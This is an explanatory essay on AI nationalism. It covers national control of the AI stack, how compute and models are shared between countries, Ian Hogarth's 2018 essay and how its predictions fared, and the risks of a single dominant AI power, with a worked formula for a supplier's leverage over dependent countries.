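# AI nationalism: the case for national AI capacity, the fear of a single dominant AI power, and the objections

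## What AI nationalism means and who controls AI today

AI nationalism is the policy of developing and controlling artificial intelligence nationally so that it serves the state's own economic and military interests. The British investor Ian Hogarth named the policy in a 2018 essay. China is an early and clear case. Its 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan made AI central to national development and a means of strategic competition, and state-backed funds have since invested in Chinese AI firms. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, covers that plan and most of the other national policies described below.

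Several neighbouring terms overlap with AI nationalism, and politicians often swap one for another.

*Sovereign AI* is AI that a state can build, run or govern without another state's permission. Governments use the term loosely, for anything from a local data centre to a home-built model. In 2025 South Korea's science ministry picked five teams to build what it calls sovereign foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other software can build on. A country can want sovereign AI for modest reasons, such as having a model that handles its language properly, without trying to outcompete other countries.

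*Techno-nationalism* is older and broader than AI nationalism. It means treating any strategic technology as a source of national power and trying to keep it from rivals. For example, the United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, under controls it tightened in 2024.

*Digital sovereignty* is a state's authority over data and online services. The standard example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which binds foreign companies that handle Europeans' personal data.

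*Autarky* means not depending on other countries at all. No country has achieved it in AI. China has come closest, by supporting Huawei's Ascend chips as a replacement for those of the American firm Nvidia, but the Chinese chips lag Nvidia's best.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, points out in *AI Arms Race 2.0* that governments design national AI programmes both to escape dependence on American firms and to attract AI investment. Much of the available investment money is American, so the two goals can conflict within a single policy.

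### The AI stack, layer by layer

How much these policies can achieve depends on what a country would have to replace. Analysts describe AI as a stack of layers, each of which depends on the ones below it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, counts five layers: energy, chips, data centres and cloud services, models, and applications.

Data centres need **energy**, and those in the United States, the largest market, used about 45% of the electricity that data centres consumed worldwide in 2024. China is adding electricity supply far faster, with more than 400 gigawatts of new capacity in a single year. In the United States and the EU, permits for a new power plant or high-voltage line can take a decade or more. Global Governance Institute's *The Illusion of AI Sovereignty* (2026), a short commentary, argues that electricity has now overtaken chips as the main bottleneck. That is plausible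 for a country that can buy all the chips it wants, but much less so for one that export controls prevent from buying them.

Minerals belong at this level too, because the hardware needs them. According to Tanner and colleagues, China does about 90% of the world's rare-earth processing and produces 98% of its primary gallium, a metal used in semiconductors. When the United States tightened its chip controls in 2023, China responded by restricting gallium and germanium exports to the country. New mines are slow and expensive to build, and they don't reduce dependence on China unless there are also refineries elsewhere to process what they produce.

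**Chips** are the layer where a newcomer is least likely to succeed quickly. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run AI models. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and it relies on about 5,000 suppliers, including the German lens maker Zeiss.

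A chip factory often takes more than five years to build, and a newcomer's finished factory would still need ASML's machines and, very likely, someone else's chip designs. The Global Governance Institute says even the United States and China are "decades away" from reproducing TSMC's whole network of suppliers and skills. It doesn't explain how it reached that estimate, so it is best read as an informed guess. Europe buys about 20% of the world's microchips and makes 9%, mostly older types. The EU aims to reach a 20% share of production by 2030.

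**Data centres and cloud services** let customers rent the computing power of chips. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The count gives equal weight to small server halls and giant campuses, so it is a poor guide to AI capacity. The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, which gives a rough idea of how long a rich newcomer would need. Building data centres is easier than replacing the cloud platforms that run on them, because those platforms come with software tools that customers find costly to leave. GAIA-X, a Franco-German attempt to link cloud providers under European data rules, was still struggling years after its launch, and American companies hold about 70% of the European cloud market.

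**Models** are the trained systems that write, code or analyse images. American and Chinese developers dominate this layer, but a latecomer can start from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run on their own machines. Tanner and colleagues cite estimates that open-source models trail proprietary ones by 15 months on average, so a country with enough hardware can have a slightly dated model almost at once. Training its own frontier model, one at or near the best performance of its time, depends on chips, data centres and power, the lower layers of the stack.

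**Applications** put models to work in places such as hospitals, banks and tax offices. No country controls this layer, and Tanner and colleagues think most states can realistically exercise some sovereignty here because local law, language and data matter more than scale. Companies can enter quickly, but staying in business is harder. The British AI platform Tract closed after two years, and its founders blamed a home market "too small, fragmented, and resistant to change". An application also depends on every layer beneath it. A health service may own its diagnostic software and still lose the use of it if a foreign supplier withdraws the underlying model.

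Waiting times are therefore shorter toward the top of the stack, and most of the bargaining power is at the bottom. Tanner and colleagues conclude that control of the full stack is out of reach for almost any country. Brookings discloses that its donors include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC, and such firms have an obvious interest in that conclusion. Brookings denies that donations influenced the work, and the case rests on facts that don't depend on who funds the research, such as there being only one maker of extreme ultraviolet machines.

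### National shares of compute and models

Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, comes closest to a single measure of national strength in AI. Stanford HAI estimates the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and finds that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country has to more than triple its compute every year to keep its share of the total.

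According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%. All other countries shared the remaining tenth, roughly. Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, now have marginal shares.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's database of chip owners and puts China's share at about 11%. Epoch's 15% is based on the performance of clusters located in China, while the 11% is based on ownership records and measures chips by the electricity they need, so the lower figure doesn't show a Chinese decline. The choice between location and ownership matters a good deal for sovereignty. A data centre in Abu Dhabi full of an American company's chips counts as Emirati by location but American by ownership.

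Ownership of AI compute is concentrated by company as well as by country. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, which warns that its data miss some owners. These companies hold most of what people call America's share of compute. The US government doesn't own the machines, so it influences the companies through law and persuasion.

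The gap between the United States and China is much narrower in models. American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30, double China's count from the year before, according to Stanford figures reported by The Next Web (2026). The two countries were even closer in quality. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that R1, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and that the top American model, from Anthropic, led by just 2.7% in March 2026. A single release can open or close a lead of that size, so the figure applies only to that month. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025. That comparison excludes state funding, which is substantial in China, but it still suggests that Chinese laboratories achieve a lot with their resources.

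The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models, according to a chart that Dror Poleg drew from Epoch's database of notable models, with data to August 2026. The database is selective, and a country that tunes small models for its own language would barely appear in it, but the chart's picture of the frontier is hard to dispute.

### Owning, having access, and making the rules

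A minister who promises AI sovereignty may mean any of three things. The first is ownership, where the state or domestic firms hold the chips, data centres or trained models. The second is assured access, where the country's hospitals, banks and armed forces can count on using good AI even during a dispute with the supplier's government. The third is regulation, the power to set rules for AI used in the country and make foreign companies obey them.

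Countries that rely on foreign AI suppliers could lose access, a risk that deserves more attention than it usually gets. The University of Cambridge's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a policy brief on Britain's choices, makes a comparison with the Covid pandemic, when having a vaccine manufacturer, AstraZeneca, at home helped Britain while other countries restricted exports. An AI supplier can cut off a customer remotely and instantly. Vaccines can be stockpiled, but an AI customer has nothing to fall back on unless it has a model running on its own machines.

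The United Arab Emirates shows how one policy can meet one of these aims and miss another. In 2024 Microsoft partnered with G42, the country's main state-aligned AI group. According to Tanner and colleagues, the Emirates own the physical infrastructure through G42, while Microsoft operates it, provides the cloud services and handles compliance under an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The policy achieves the aim of ownership but largely fails on regulation, because an American company makes many of the decisions on governance, compliance and security. It partly achieves the aim of access, since the country gets far more advanced compute at home than it could have built alone, but only for as long as Microsoft and the law that binds it permit.

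The Emirati government may well consider this an acceptable trade-off. It has also kept more independence in AI models, where an Abu Dhabi university and a G42 company built Jais, an Arabic model used in the public sector.

Europe has nearly the reverse problem. The EU's AI Act makes market entry conditional on meeting safety and fundamental-rights requirements, so the EU is strong on regulation, but it imports more than 80% of its technology stack. The aims can also conflict. The Cambridge brief finds that British policymakers sideline competition policy when they fear that intervention would deter foreign investors. A government in that position gives up some power to regulate in exchange for access, usually without saying so.

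### The American, Chinese and European versions

*Diplomacy in the age of AI* (Truby, Dahdal and colleagues, 2026) compares the strategies of the United States, China and the EU, including techno-nationalism, outreach through infrastructure and technical standards, and regulatory diplomacy, which means using one's own rules to shape conduct abroad. Each power roughly matches one of these strategies, but all three borrow from one another.

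American policy mostly emphasises security and the strength of private firms. In addition to imposing export controls, the government took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. An executive order of July 2025 also set up a programme to export complete packages of American hardware, models and security tools, so that allies build on American technology rather than Chinese systems.

China pursues self-reliance at home while building infrastructure abroad. It has signed agreements with around 40 countries under its Digital Silk Road, which finances cables, data centres and surveillance equipment, and Chinese firms are active in the international bodies that write technical standards. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chinese companies are releasing models in local languages in important emerging markets as they expand their cloud business there. This is attractive to a government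 that wants AI in its own language soon and has little money. But the recipient then depends on Chinese equipment and software, and some of these deals have come with data security risks and opaque loan terms.

The EU's version of AI nationalism began with regulation. Its market is large enough that foreign companies often adopt European standards rather than leave. Since 2025 the Commission has put more emphasis on building AI capacity, with plans for very large public-private computing sites. It has also proposed loosening parts of the EU's digital legislation, including the AI Act.

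Most other governments with AI ambitions are known in the literature as middle powers. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses the term for countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence how it develops. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, expressed their anxiety when he said that "there is no such thing as happy vassalage".

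Whether the EU belongs in this group is debatable. Tanner and colleagues rank it beside the United States and China as a leader across most of the stack, using a points system that adds up its member states' strengths in areas such as networks, data and governance. Chatham House includes EU initiatives in its study of middle powers. The compute figures support Chatham House's approach, since the largest member states barely appear in them. Yet the Netherlands, clearly a middle power, is home to ASML, whose machines neither the United States nor China can get elsewhere.

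## Ian Hogarth's 2018 essay and how its predictions fared

Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, published *AI Nationalism* in June 2018 after spending nine months presenting its argument to researchers, politicians and other investors. He predicted that rapid progress in machine learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would produce a new kind of geopolitics, in which governments would compete to lead in AI and protect their own companies from foreign buyers.

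Some of his evidence came from board games. AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat a world champion at Go in March 2016 after training on 30 million moves by human experts. Eighteen months later DeepMind released AlphaZero, which beat AlphaGo after learning only from games against itself. Hogarth saw a "huge gulf" between AlphaZero and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine as capable as people across most intellectual work, but he thought AlphaZero might be a small step towards it.

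### Why he expected a race

Hogarth saw three ways in which machine learning could upset relations between states. First, commercial uses would create vast businesses and destroy millions of jobs, so the country that invested most effectively might end up with the strongest economy. Second, autonomous weapons and better tools for cyberattack could give military supremacy to whichever country invested earliest and most aggressively. Third, more general AI would eventually speed up science, which Hogarth suspected was the most profound source of instability. He imagined a state whose lead in AI let it build the first viable fusion reactor.

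Hogarth acknowledged that these were extreme cases, but his argument depends only on governments taking them seriously. Governments had quickly become involved in nuclear technology and oil, and he expected them to do the same with AI because it has even more uses.

Hogarth expected the effects to differ by country. Carmaking accounted for over 10% of Germany's economy and 4% of Britain's, so self-driving cars threatened Germany more. Wages matter too, because machines compete best where labour is expensive. Hogarth had invested in a Canadian maker of floor-cleaning robots, and its orders were growing fastest in Australia, where cleaners cost more. He put most emphasis on who owned the technology. Seven companies, all American or Chinese, dominated commercial AI: Google, Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba.

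Hogarth used "arms race" mostly to mean a competition in which the value of an advance depends partly on being ahead of a rival, and only secondarily to mean a race for actual weapons. He thought the race had already begun. China set up a national chip fund in 2014. In 2016 some 60 million people watched AlphaGo play the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, and Hogarth compared the match's effect on China to that of the Sputnik launch. South Korea announced $863 million for AI research, partly in response to the match, and in 2017 China published its plan to lead the world by 2030.

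Hogarth argued that rivalry would raise spending, which would probably speed up progress and bring AGI sooner. In 2018 states were still spending far less than the big companies. Britain was putting about £500 million into AI over several years, and Hogarth asked what would happen if it spent something closer to its annual defence budget of £45 billion. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, went from no employees to more than 100,000 in three years. He thought that if governments moved like that again, investment in AI could grow ten- to a hundredfold.

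### The nine actions

Hogarth listed nine things a state can do to advance its interests in AI, roughly from most to least common over the previous decade. Most of the examples here come from other parts of his essay.

1. Fund research and universities, as South Korea did after the AlphaGo match.
2. Shape standards and regulations to suit domestic concerns and companies. China, for instance, began to require a review of data leaving the country.
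3. Subsidise venture capital, which puts public money into AI companies indirectly.
4. Invest directly in key companies. There was talk in 2018 of the Chinese state taking 1% "special management shares" in its technology firms.
5. Become a key customer of a national champion. Chinese local and national government did this for SenseTime, a computer-vision company.
6. Block foreign takeovers of domestic AI companies. France announced in January 2018 that such takeovers would need government approval.
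7. Block foreign investment in those companies. The United States was increasingly using CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, to keep out Chinese money.
8. Block partnerships between domestic and foreign companies. American officials were considering emergency economic powers for this purpose in April 2018.
9. Nationalise key companies.

The first five actions help companies, mostly with money or favourable rules. The last four override what the owners want, which makes them politically harder. The most testable claim in the essay is Hogarth's prediction of "a lot more activity at the bottom of the list" over the following few years.

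### The fear of becoming a customer state

Hogarth drew on Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing venture capitalist who had worked at Google China, to describe the prospects of countries without AI giants of their own. Lee argued that automation would put people out of work everywhere while the profits went to American and Chinese companies. Most governments couldn't tax those profits, so they would have no money to support the unemployed. They would have to become economic dependents of whichever country supplied their AI software, taking welfare subsidies in exchange for letting its companies keep profiting from their citizens.

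Hogarth called this "tantamount to a new kind of colonialism". He saw an early sign of it in Zimbabwe, which had agreed in March 2018 to send a database of its citizens' faces to CloudWalk, a start-up in Guangzhou. CloudWalk would use the data to improve its algorithms and provide Zimbabwe with facial recognition in return. In the week the essay came out, Matt Clifford's newsletter, *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, called countries in this position "AI client states" and described the Zimbabwean deal as "the thin end of the wedge".

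Lee's argument is weakest in its claim about tax. A government can tax foreign companies' sales on its territory without their home country's agreement. The threat of retaliation may deter it, but that is a problem of bargaining power, and a group of customer countries could have more bargaining power if they acted together.

Governments worried about AI dependence in 2026 mainly fear losing access. *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* (Daws, 2026) reports that the British government's scientific advisers warned in October that the country risked becoming "a high-value AI customer". George Williamson, who heads the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, wants Britain to have its own AI because other countries could cut off the systems it uses now (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). Nobody in this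 debate is proposing Lee's exchange of welfare payments for market access, and the mass unemployment that would make it necessary hasn't happened. Lee and Hogarth were right that dependence would become a political problem, but they expected it to show up first in tax revenue and jobs.

### The sale of DeepMind

Hogarth's main example was DeepMind, a British company that Google bought for £400 million in 2014, before AlphaGo made it famous. By 2018 he considered it arguably the most important AI laboratory in the world. It was still in London, but Britain no longer had an independent company that could serve as its national champion. He asked whether the government should have blocked the sale and whether it should buy DeepMind back.

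The British government doesn't seem to have considered the question in 2014. The AI Now Institute found that it made no formal statement on DeepMind's sale, and that DeepMind came up only once in Parliament that year, in a House of Lords debate on research months later. The institute also reports that excluding DeepMind, Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers falls from 7.2% to 1.9%.

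Hogarth thought Google had been an excellent parent company to DeepMind, and he estimated that an independent DeepMind would have needed to raise close to half a billion dollars between 2014 and 2018 to do the same work. Few investors would have given that much to a company without revenue in 2014. According to the AI Now Institute, DeepMind itself cited access to compute as a reason for selling. This weakens the case for a veto. Blocking the takeover (the sixth action on Hogarth's list) would have left DeepMind short of money and computers unless the state had also paid for them (the fourth).

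Buying DeepMind back would have been even harder. Hogarth wondered whether Google would want $5 billion, $10 billion or $50 billion, and doubted that it would sell to a competitor at almost any price. He also expected little help from British politicians. Conservative MPs kept bringing up British Leyland, the carmaker whose nationalisation ended badly, and Labour's leaders were more interested in railways. Clifford, who later advised the government on AI, disagreed about Labour, because he had heard from people close to its leadership that they were seriously interested in radical technology policy. No purchase followed, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, so a British government would now have to separate the two before it could buy DeepMind.

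### What he wanted to happen

Most of the essay is prediction, and Hogarth stressed that predicting something is different from endorsing it. "Nationalism is a dangerous path", he wrote, particularly at a time when the international order is changing. He wanted AI to end up as a global public good, like GPS or the protocols that run the internet, under a non-profit organisation he described as a cross between Wikipedia and the UN. His nearest existing example was OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, which set up a for-profit arm in 2019.

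Hogarth thought it naive to expect to jump straight to that goal. In the meantime he favoured what he called "AI patriotism" for smaller countries, a term he based on George Orwell's 1945 essay on nationalism. Orwell described patriotism as devotion to a way of life that one has no wish to force on others, and nationalism as inseparable from the desire for power. Hogarth wanted Britain to invest in and protect its AI companies so that it could defend its economic interests and have "a credible seat at the table" when countries negotiated over AI.

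Orwell's distinction is about motives, which makes it hard to apply to policy. Any of the nine actions could be patriotic or nationalist. A government that blocks a takeover will call the decision defensive, and American officials say the same about keeping chips from China. Hogarth partly avoided the problem by limiting AI patriotism to smaller countries, which can't dominate anyone. But he expected state investment to speed up the race and didn't explain why investment by Britain or Canada would be an exception.

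He also believed that stronger small countries would make it more likely that AI became a global public good. The only mechanism he offered was that these countries would have a say in decisions about AI, but a country with a valuable national champion could just as well use that influence to protect the company. Hogarth also had a possible conflict of interest, because he invests in start-ups and investors in British AI companies would gain from the policy he recommended. That doesn't make him wrong, and he disclosed his stake in the one portfolio company he used as evidence.

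The British government has since moved close to Hogarth's position. In April 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised a "decisive move" towards backing British companies in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's statement *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. She added that AI sovereignty was "not about isolationism" and that Britain would continue to welcome foreign investment.

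### How the predictions fared

Six years after the essay appeared, the AI Now Institute called it prescient because talk of an AI arms race had become mainstream. But the institute argues that the wish to do well in the race led British policymakers down a "blind alley", chasing rankings and frontier research without working out what a domestic AI industry was for. Hogarth had spent months urging politicians to take the competition seriously, so he helped bring about some of what he predicted, though the American and Chinese programmes hardly depended on him.

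Hogarth was right about takeovers. Britain passed the National Security and Investment Act in 2021, which lets ministers block or undo deals in sensitive sectors, including AI. In 2022 they ordered the Chinese-owned company Nexperia to sell most of its stake in Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh chip factory it had already bought. Hogarth had suggested that governments might reverse acquisitions as well as block them, and this was a clear example, although the factory made fairly simple chips and the buyer wasn't American. The order doesn't show that ministers would stop Google from buying another DeepMind, which was the case he cared about.

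Hogarth's prediction about partnerships was broadly right, but he didn't foresee the form the restrictions would take. The blocking actions on his list all protect a country's own companies from foreigners, whereas the most important measures since then have denied foreigners American products and money. The main example is export controls on chips, which are not among his nine actions. American rules that took effect in January 2025 also stop investors from funding certain Chinese AI and chip companies. By 2026 the United States was restricting AI models as well. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) describes temporary limits on access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the White House apparently imposed at its own discretion and which alarmed European governments.

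This gap in the list matters for his advice because, even if a country blocks every foreign takeover, its start-ups can still lose access to the chips and models they depend on.

**State investment** has grown, as he expected, but Britain's is far below the £45 billion he imagined in his thought experiment. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* puts the British plan at £1.1 billion, about a fortieth of that sum. Governments have also become more willing to own shares. The United States has taken a stake in Intel, and Britain launched a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The fund has invested in Ineffable Intelligence, a new model developer started by a former DeepMind researcher, and in Isomorphic Labs, which The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister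 to attend Cabinet* identifies as a company of Alphabet, Google's parent. Some of Britain's sovereignty money has therefore gone to the corporate group that bought DeepMind. No government has taken the ninth action, nationalising a leading AI laboratory.

Hogarth's clearest miss was on antitrust. He predicted that the US government would not act against Google and Amazon because it would care more about its position against China. He quoted Facebook chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing, which said that breaking up the company "strengthens Chinese companies". But the US Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, and in August 2024 a federal judge ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. The Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in September 2023.

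The remedy in the search case arguably fits part of the prediction, but it is weak support for Hogarth's theory. In September 2025 the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, for reasons that had little to do with China. The judge thought the government had asked for too much and that AI companies were giving Google new competition.

Hogarth was also wrong about **compute**. In 2018 the leading companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it, which is small next to a government's budget, so he concluded that Germany, Singapore, the UK or Canada could "in theory" compete head to head with the United States and China. The comparison was misleading even then, because a government has to pay for hospitals and pensions before it buys chips, while a technology company can spend most of its spare cash on chips. By 2023 Britain had 1.4% of the world's computing capacity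 and ranked tenth, behind Italy, Russia and Finland, according to figures that the AI Now Institute cites. It had ranked third in 2005. Five American companies now own most of the world's AI compute.

Hogarth's second argument for smaller countries was talent. He guessed that perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to the leading edge of AI research, and that Britain and Canada had far more than their share of them. He also saw that the biggest countries would win if progress turned out to need large numbers of competent engineers instead of a few exceptional scientists. The DeepMind sale suggests another problem, that exceptional scientists go where the computers are.

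Hogarth's smaller prediction about secrecy has held up fairly well. He expected laboratories to stop publishing some of their research so that criminals and hostile states couldn't use it. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks. Even the British government's testers don't learn how companies train their best models. Commercial rivalry would produce much of this secrecy anyway, so Hogarth may have been only partly right about the cause.

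### What Hogarth has done since

In April 2023 the Financial Times published Hogarth's essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023). By then the race that worried him most was between companies, and he wrote that they were running towards a finish line "without an understanding of what lies on the other side". He warned that AI could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race" (quoted in Longreads, 2023). He wanted the laboratories to cooperate, accept government oversight and spend more on alignment, which is research into making AI systems do what people intend. According to a newspaper column reposted by Today in the Markets, he also proposed that legislators question the heads of the laboratories under oath about safety, and that countries jointly set up an agency to research AGI, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

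Two months later, on 12 June 2023, the government appointed him chair of a new taskforce on large AI models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025). The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and then, in February 2025, the AI Security Institute. He was still chair in July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had just abolished the department that ran the institute. That month, Raconteur reported Hogarth's warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganise departments at random.

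The institute tests advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It has about 100 staff and £360 million of government money, according to The New York Times, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic, and he sold his stake after joining the institute to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth called the decision to sell "expensive" but right, and said he believed "the government has a role to play" in getting the technology right.

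Much of this fits the 2018 essay, in which Hogarth already feared that competition would bring AGI sooner and wanted more research on reducing the risks. He also asked for an international counterweight to national programmes, modelled on the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control. Clifford pointed out in 2018 that the plan had failed. The CERN-like agency proposed in 2023 is a more modest version of the same idea, since it would share research without requiring anyone to give up what they have.

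Hogarth's 2018 call for Britain to build up its own AI companies is harder to reconcile with his 2023 call to slow the race, since it is odd to help another competitor enter a race that should slow down. He could reply that he had different races in mind, one between states and one between companies, and that a government with expertise can restrain companies. That reply works for the institute, which builds no rival model and has found serious safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, but it is a much weaker defence of state investment in new model developers, which adds to the competition he wanted to calm in 2023. His government work is much closer to the 2023 essay than to the industrial policy he recommended in 2018.

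The institute is also the best test so far of his claim that national strength gives a smaller country influence. It was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Mythos for safety testing, according to The New York Times. In 10 Downing Street's late-2026 statement *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Britain got this standing by learning to test other countries' models, without owning a national champion. But its access depends on the goodwill of American companies. UA.News' *ATI head Williamson urges Britain to develop its own AI*, which summarises a Guardian report, says that leading laboratories asked for their models to go to the American testers before the British ones. The British institute has no regulatory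 power to insist on seeing them sooner.

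## Why a single dominant AI power might be dangerous

In a unipolar AI world, a single state, or the firms under its law, holds a decisive lead in AI. Hogarth came close to this idea, but his 2018 essay never uses the word "unipolar", and searches turned up no later talk or interview in which he used it.

Hogarth wrote that each of his three sources of instability has an "extreme case" in which one country ends up far ahead. For science, he compared that country to Wakanda, the fictional kingdom in Marvel comics whose technology outclasses everyone else's. He gave each of these cases only a sentence or two, and for most of the essay he worried about two leading powers. He described countries that would depend on "China or the United States", and he wanted British companies to be independent of both. Other writers have supplied most of the argument against one-country supremacy.

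That argument has four premises:

1. A lead in AI can last long enough, and grow large enough, to matter strategically.
2. The leading country can use its lead to coerce others.
3. Nobody can reliably correct the leader's mistakes or stop its abuses.
4. More centres of AI capability would reduce these dangers.

If the first three premises are true, a single dominant AI power is dangerous. A government justifying its own AI programme on these grounds also needs the fourth premise, which is the hardest to defend.

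### Whether a lead can last

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the first premise its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He says a project has a *decisive strategic advantage* if its technology and other resources would let it take control of the whole world. If it does, the result may be a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making body at the top. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or even an AI system acting on its own, so the term doesn't imply that the outcome is bad.

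Bostrom's reasoning depends on how far the nearest rival lags behind the leader and how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Suppose the rival is six months behind. If the transition takes a few weeks, the leader completes it before the rival has begun. If it takes decades, both go through it at nearly the same time and neither gets far ahead. Bostrom thought either result was possible if the transition took months or a few years.

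Niall Ferguson, a historian, Lisa Klaassen, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, published an essay on AI empires in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026. According to Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026), they estimate that the United States is about six months ahead of China in advanced chatbots and software tools, while China is ahead in robotics and industrial automation.

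The value of a six-month lead depends on how fast AI is improving. Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech she gave as technology secretary, said that AI capabilities were doubling every four months, down from eight. With a doubling time of eight months, a leader who is six months ahead has systems about 1.7 times as capable as its rival's. With four months the ratio is 2.8, and if AI ever improved itself so quickly that capability doubled every month, it would be 64. Kendall didn't say what measure she was using, and a doubling on a test of programming tasks needn't mean a doubling of military or economic power, but this widening gap is why people who expect very fast progress worry about small leads.

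The American nuclear monopoly gives a reason to doubt that an early lead in AI would last. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Bostrom considers whether it could have used that monopoly to create a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, perhaps by threatening to destroy any rival's weapons programme. It didn't try, and the Soviet Union built its own bomb. A temporary advantage becomes permanent only if the leader is willing to do something drastic with it, or if the technology prevents rivals from catching up.

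A leader can also undo its own lead. Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), a Chinese translation of part of the *Foreign Affairs* essay, gives the example of HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship Britain launched in 1906 that made the Royal Navy's existing battle fleet obsolete. Germany could then compete from an almost equal starting point, and Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914. A cheaper way to train AI could similarly reduce the advantage of owning the largest data centres, although their owners would also be well placed to adopt it.

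So far China has stayed close to the frontier with much less money. Zee News' *AI की अगली महाशक्ति कौन* (2026) reports estimates that the top Chinese internet companies would spend only 15–20% as much on AI infrastructure in 2026 as the big American cloud companies. Chinese state funds also invested in AI firms. Their total over the 24 years from 2000 to 2023 was nearly two-thirds of American private investment in AI in 2025 alone.

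The evidence from models therefore doesn't show a decisive lead. The premise becomes much more plausible if AI starts to greatly speed up AI research or if the leader can keep rivals from getting chips.

Political leaders may act on the belief that the winner in AI will take everything, whether or not it is true. The Princeton historian Harold James, in *USA und China*, quotes Donald Trump telling the UN General Assembly that whoever wins at superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) simply wins. James thinks Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, confuse the sensible belief that AI is useful with the belief that it gives its owner almost absolute power. He calls the resulting zero-sum thinking dangerous. His criticism also applies to anyone who argues for a national AI programme by assuming that the winner takes all.

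### How a leader could coerce others

A country doesn't need anything like a decisive strategic advantage to put pressure on its customers. It only needs them to rely on something they can't quickly replace. A simple formula gives the rough size of that pressure:

leverage = (yearly value of the foreign model − yearly value of the best substitute) × years needed to switch

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that a country's hospitals, banks and offices get $10 billion of value a year from a foreign model and would need three years to build or buy an equally good one. If the country has no substitute in the meantime, a cut-off would cost it $30 billion, so it would be better off giving in to any demand that cost less.

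Now suppose the country already runs a weaker model that would provide $7 billion of value a year in the same jobs. A cut-off would then cost it $3 billion a year, or $9 billion over three years. Although no one would choose the weaker model in normal times, having it removes $21 billion of the supplier's leverage, because the country can use it while looking for a full replacement.

A backup model protects a country much less if it exists only as a plan than if public services already know how to use it. If the country needs a year to install the weaker model, it loses $10 billion in the first year and $3 billion in each of the next two, or $16 billion in all.

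A backup also costs money to keep ready, so it is a kind of insurance. Suppose it costs $1 billion a year and would save the country $21 billion in a cut-off. If the chance of a cut-off is 5% a year, the expected saving is $1.05 billion a year, and the country roughly breaks even. At a 1% chance, the backup looks like a waste unless the country also values being able to refuse demands. Much of the disagreement about sovereign AI is about how likely a cut-off is. Many governments raised their estimates in June 2026, when an American order cut foreign users off from two Anthropic models.

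The formula leaves out some important things, including how much a substitute's value depends on the job. A slightly older model may translate documents nearly as well as the newest one. But in cyber defence, where attackers may have the newest model, an older one may miss exactly the weaknesses those attackers find, which would make it worth very little. So the average across a whole economy can hide a serious gap in a few services.

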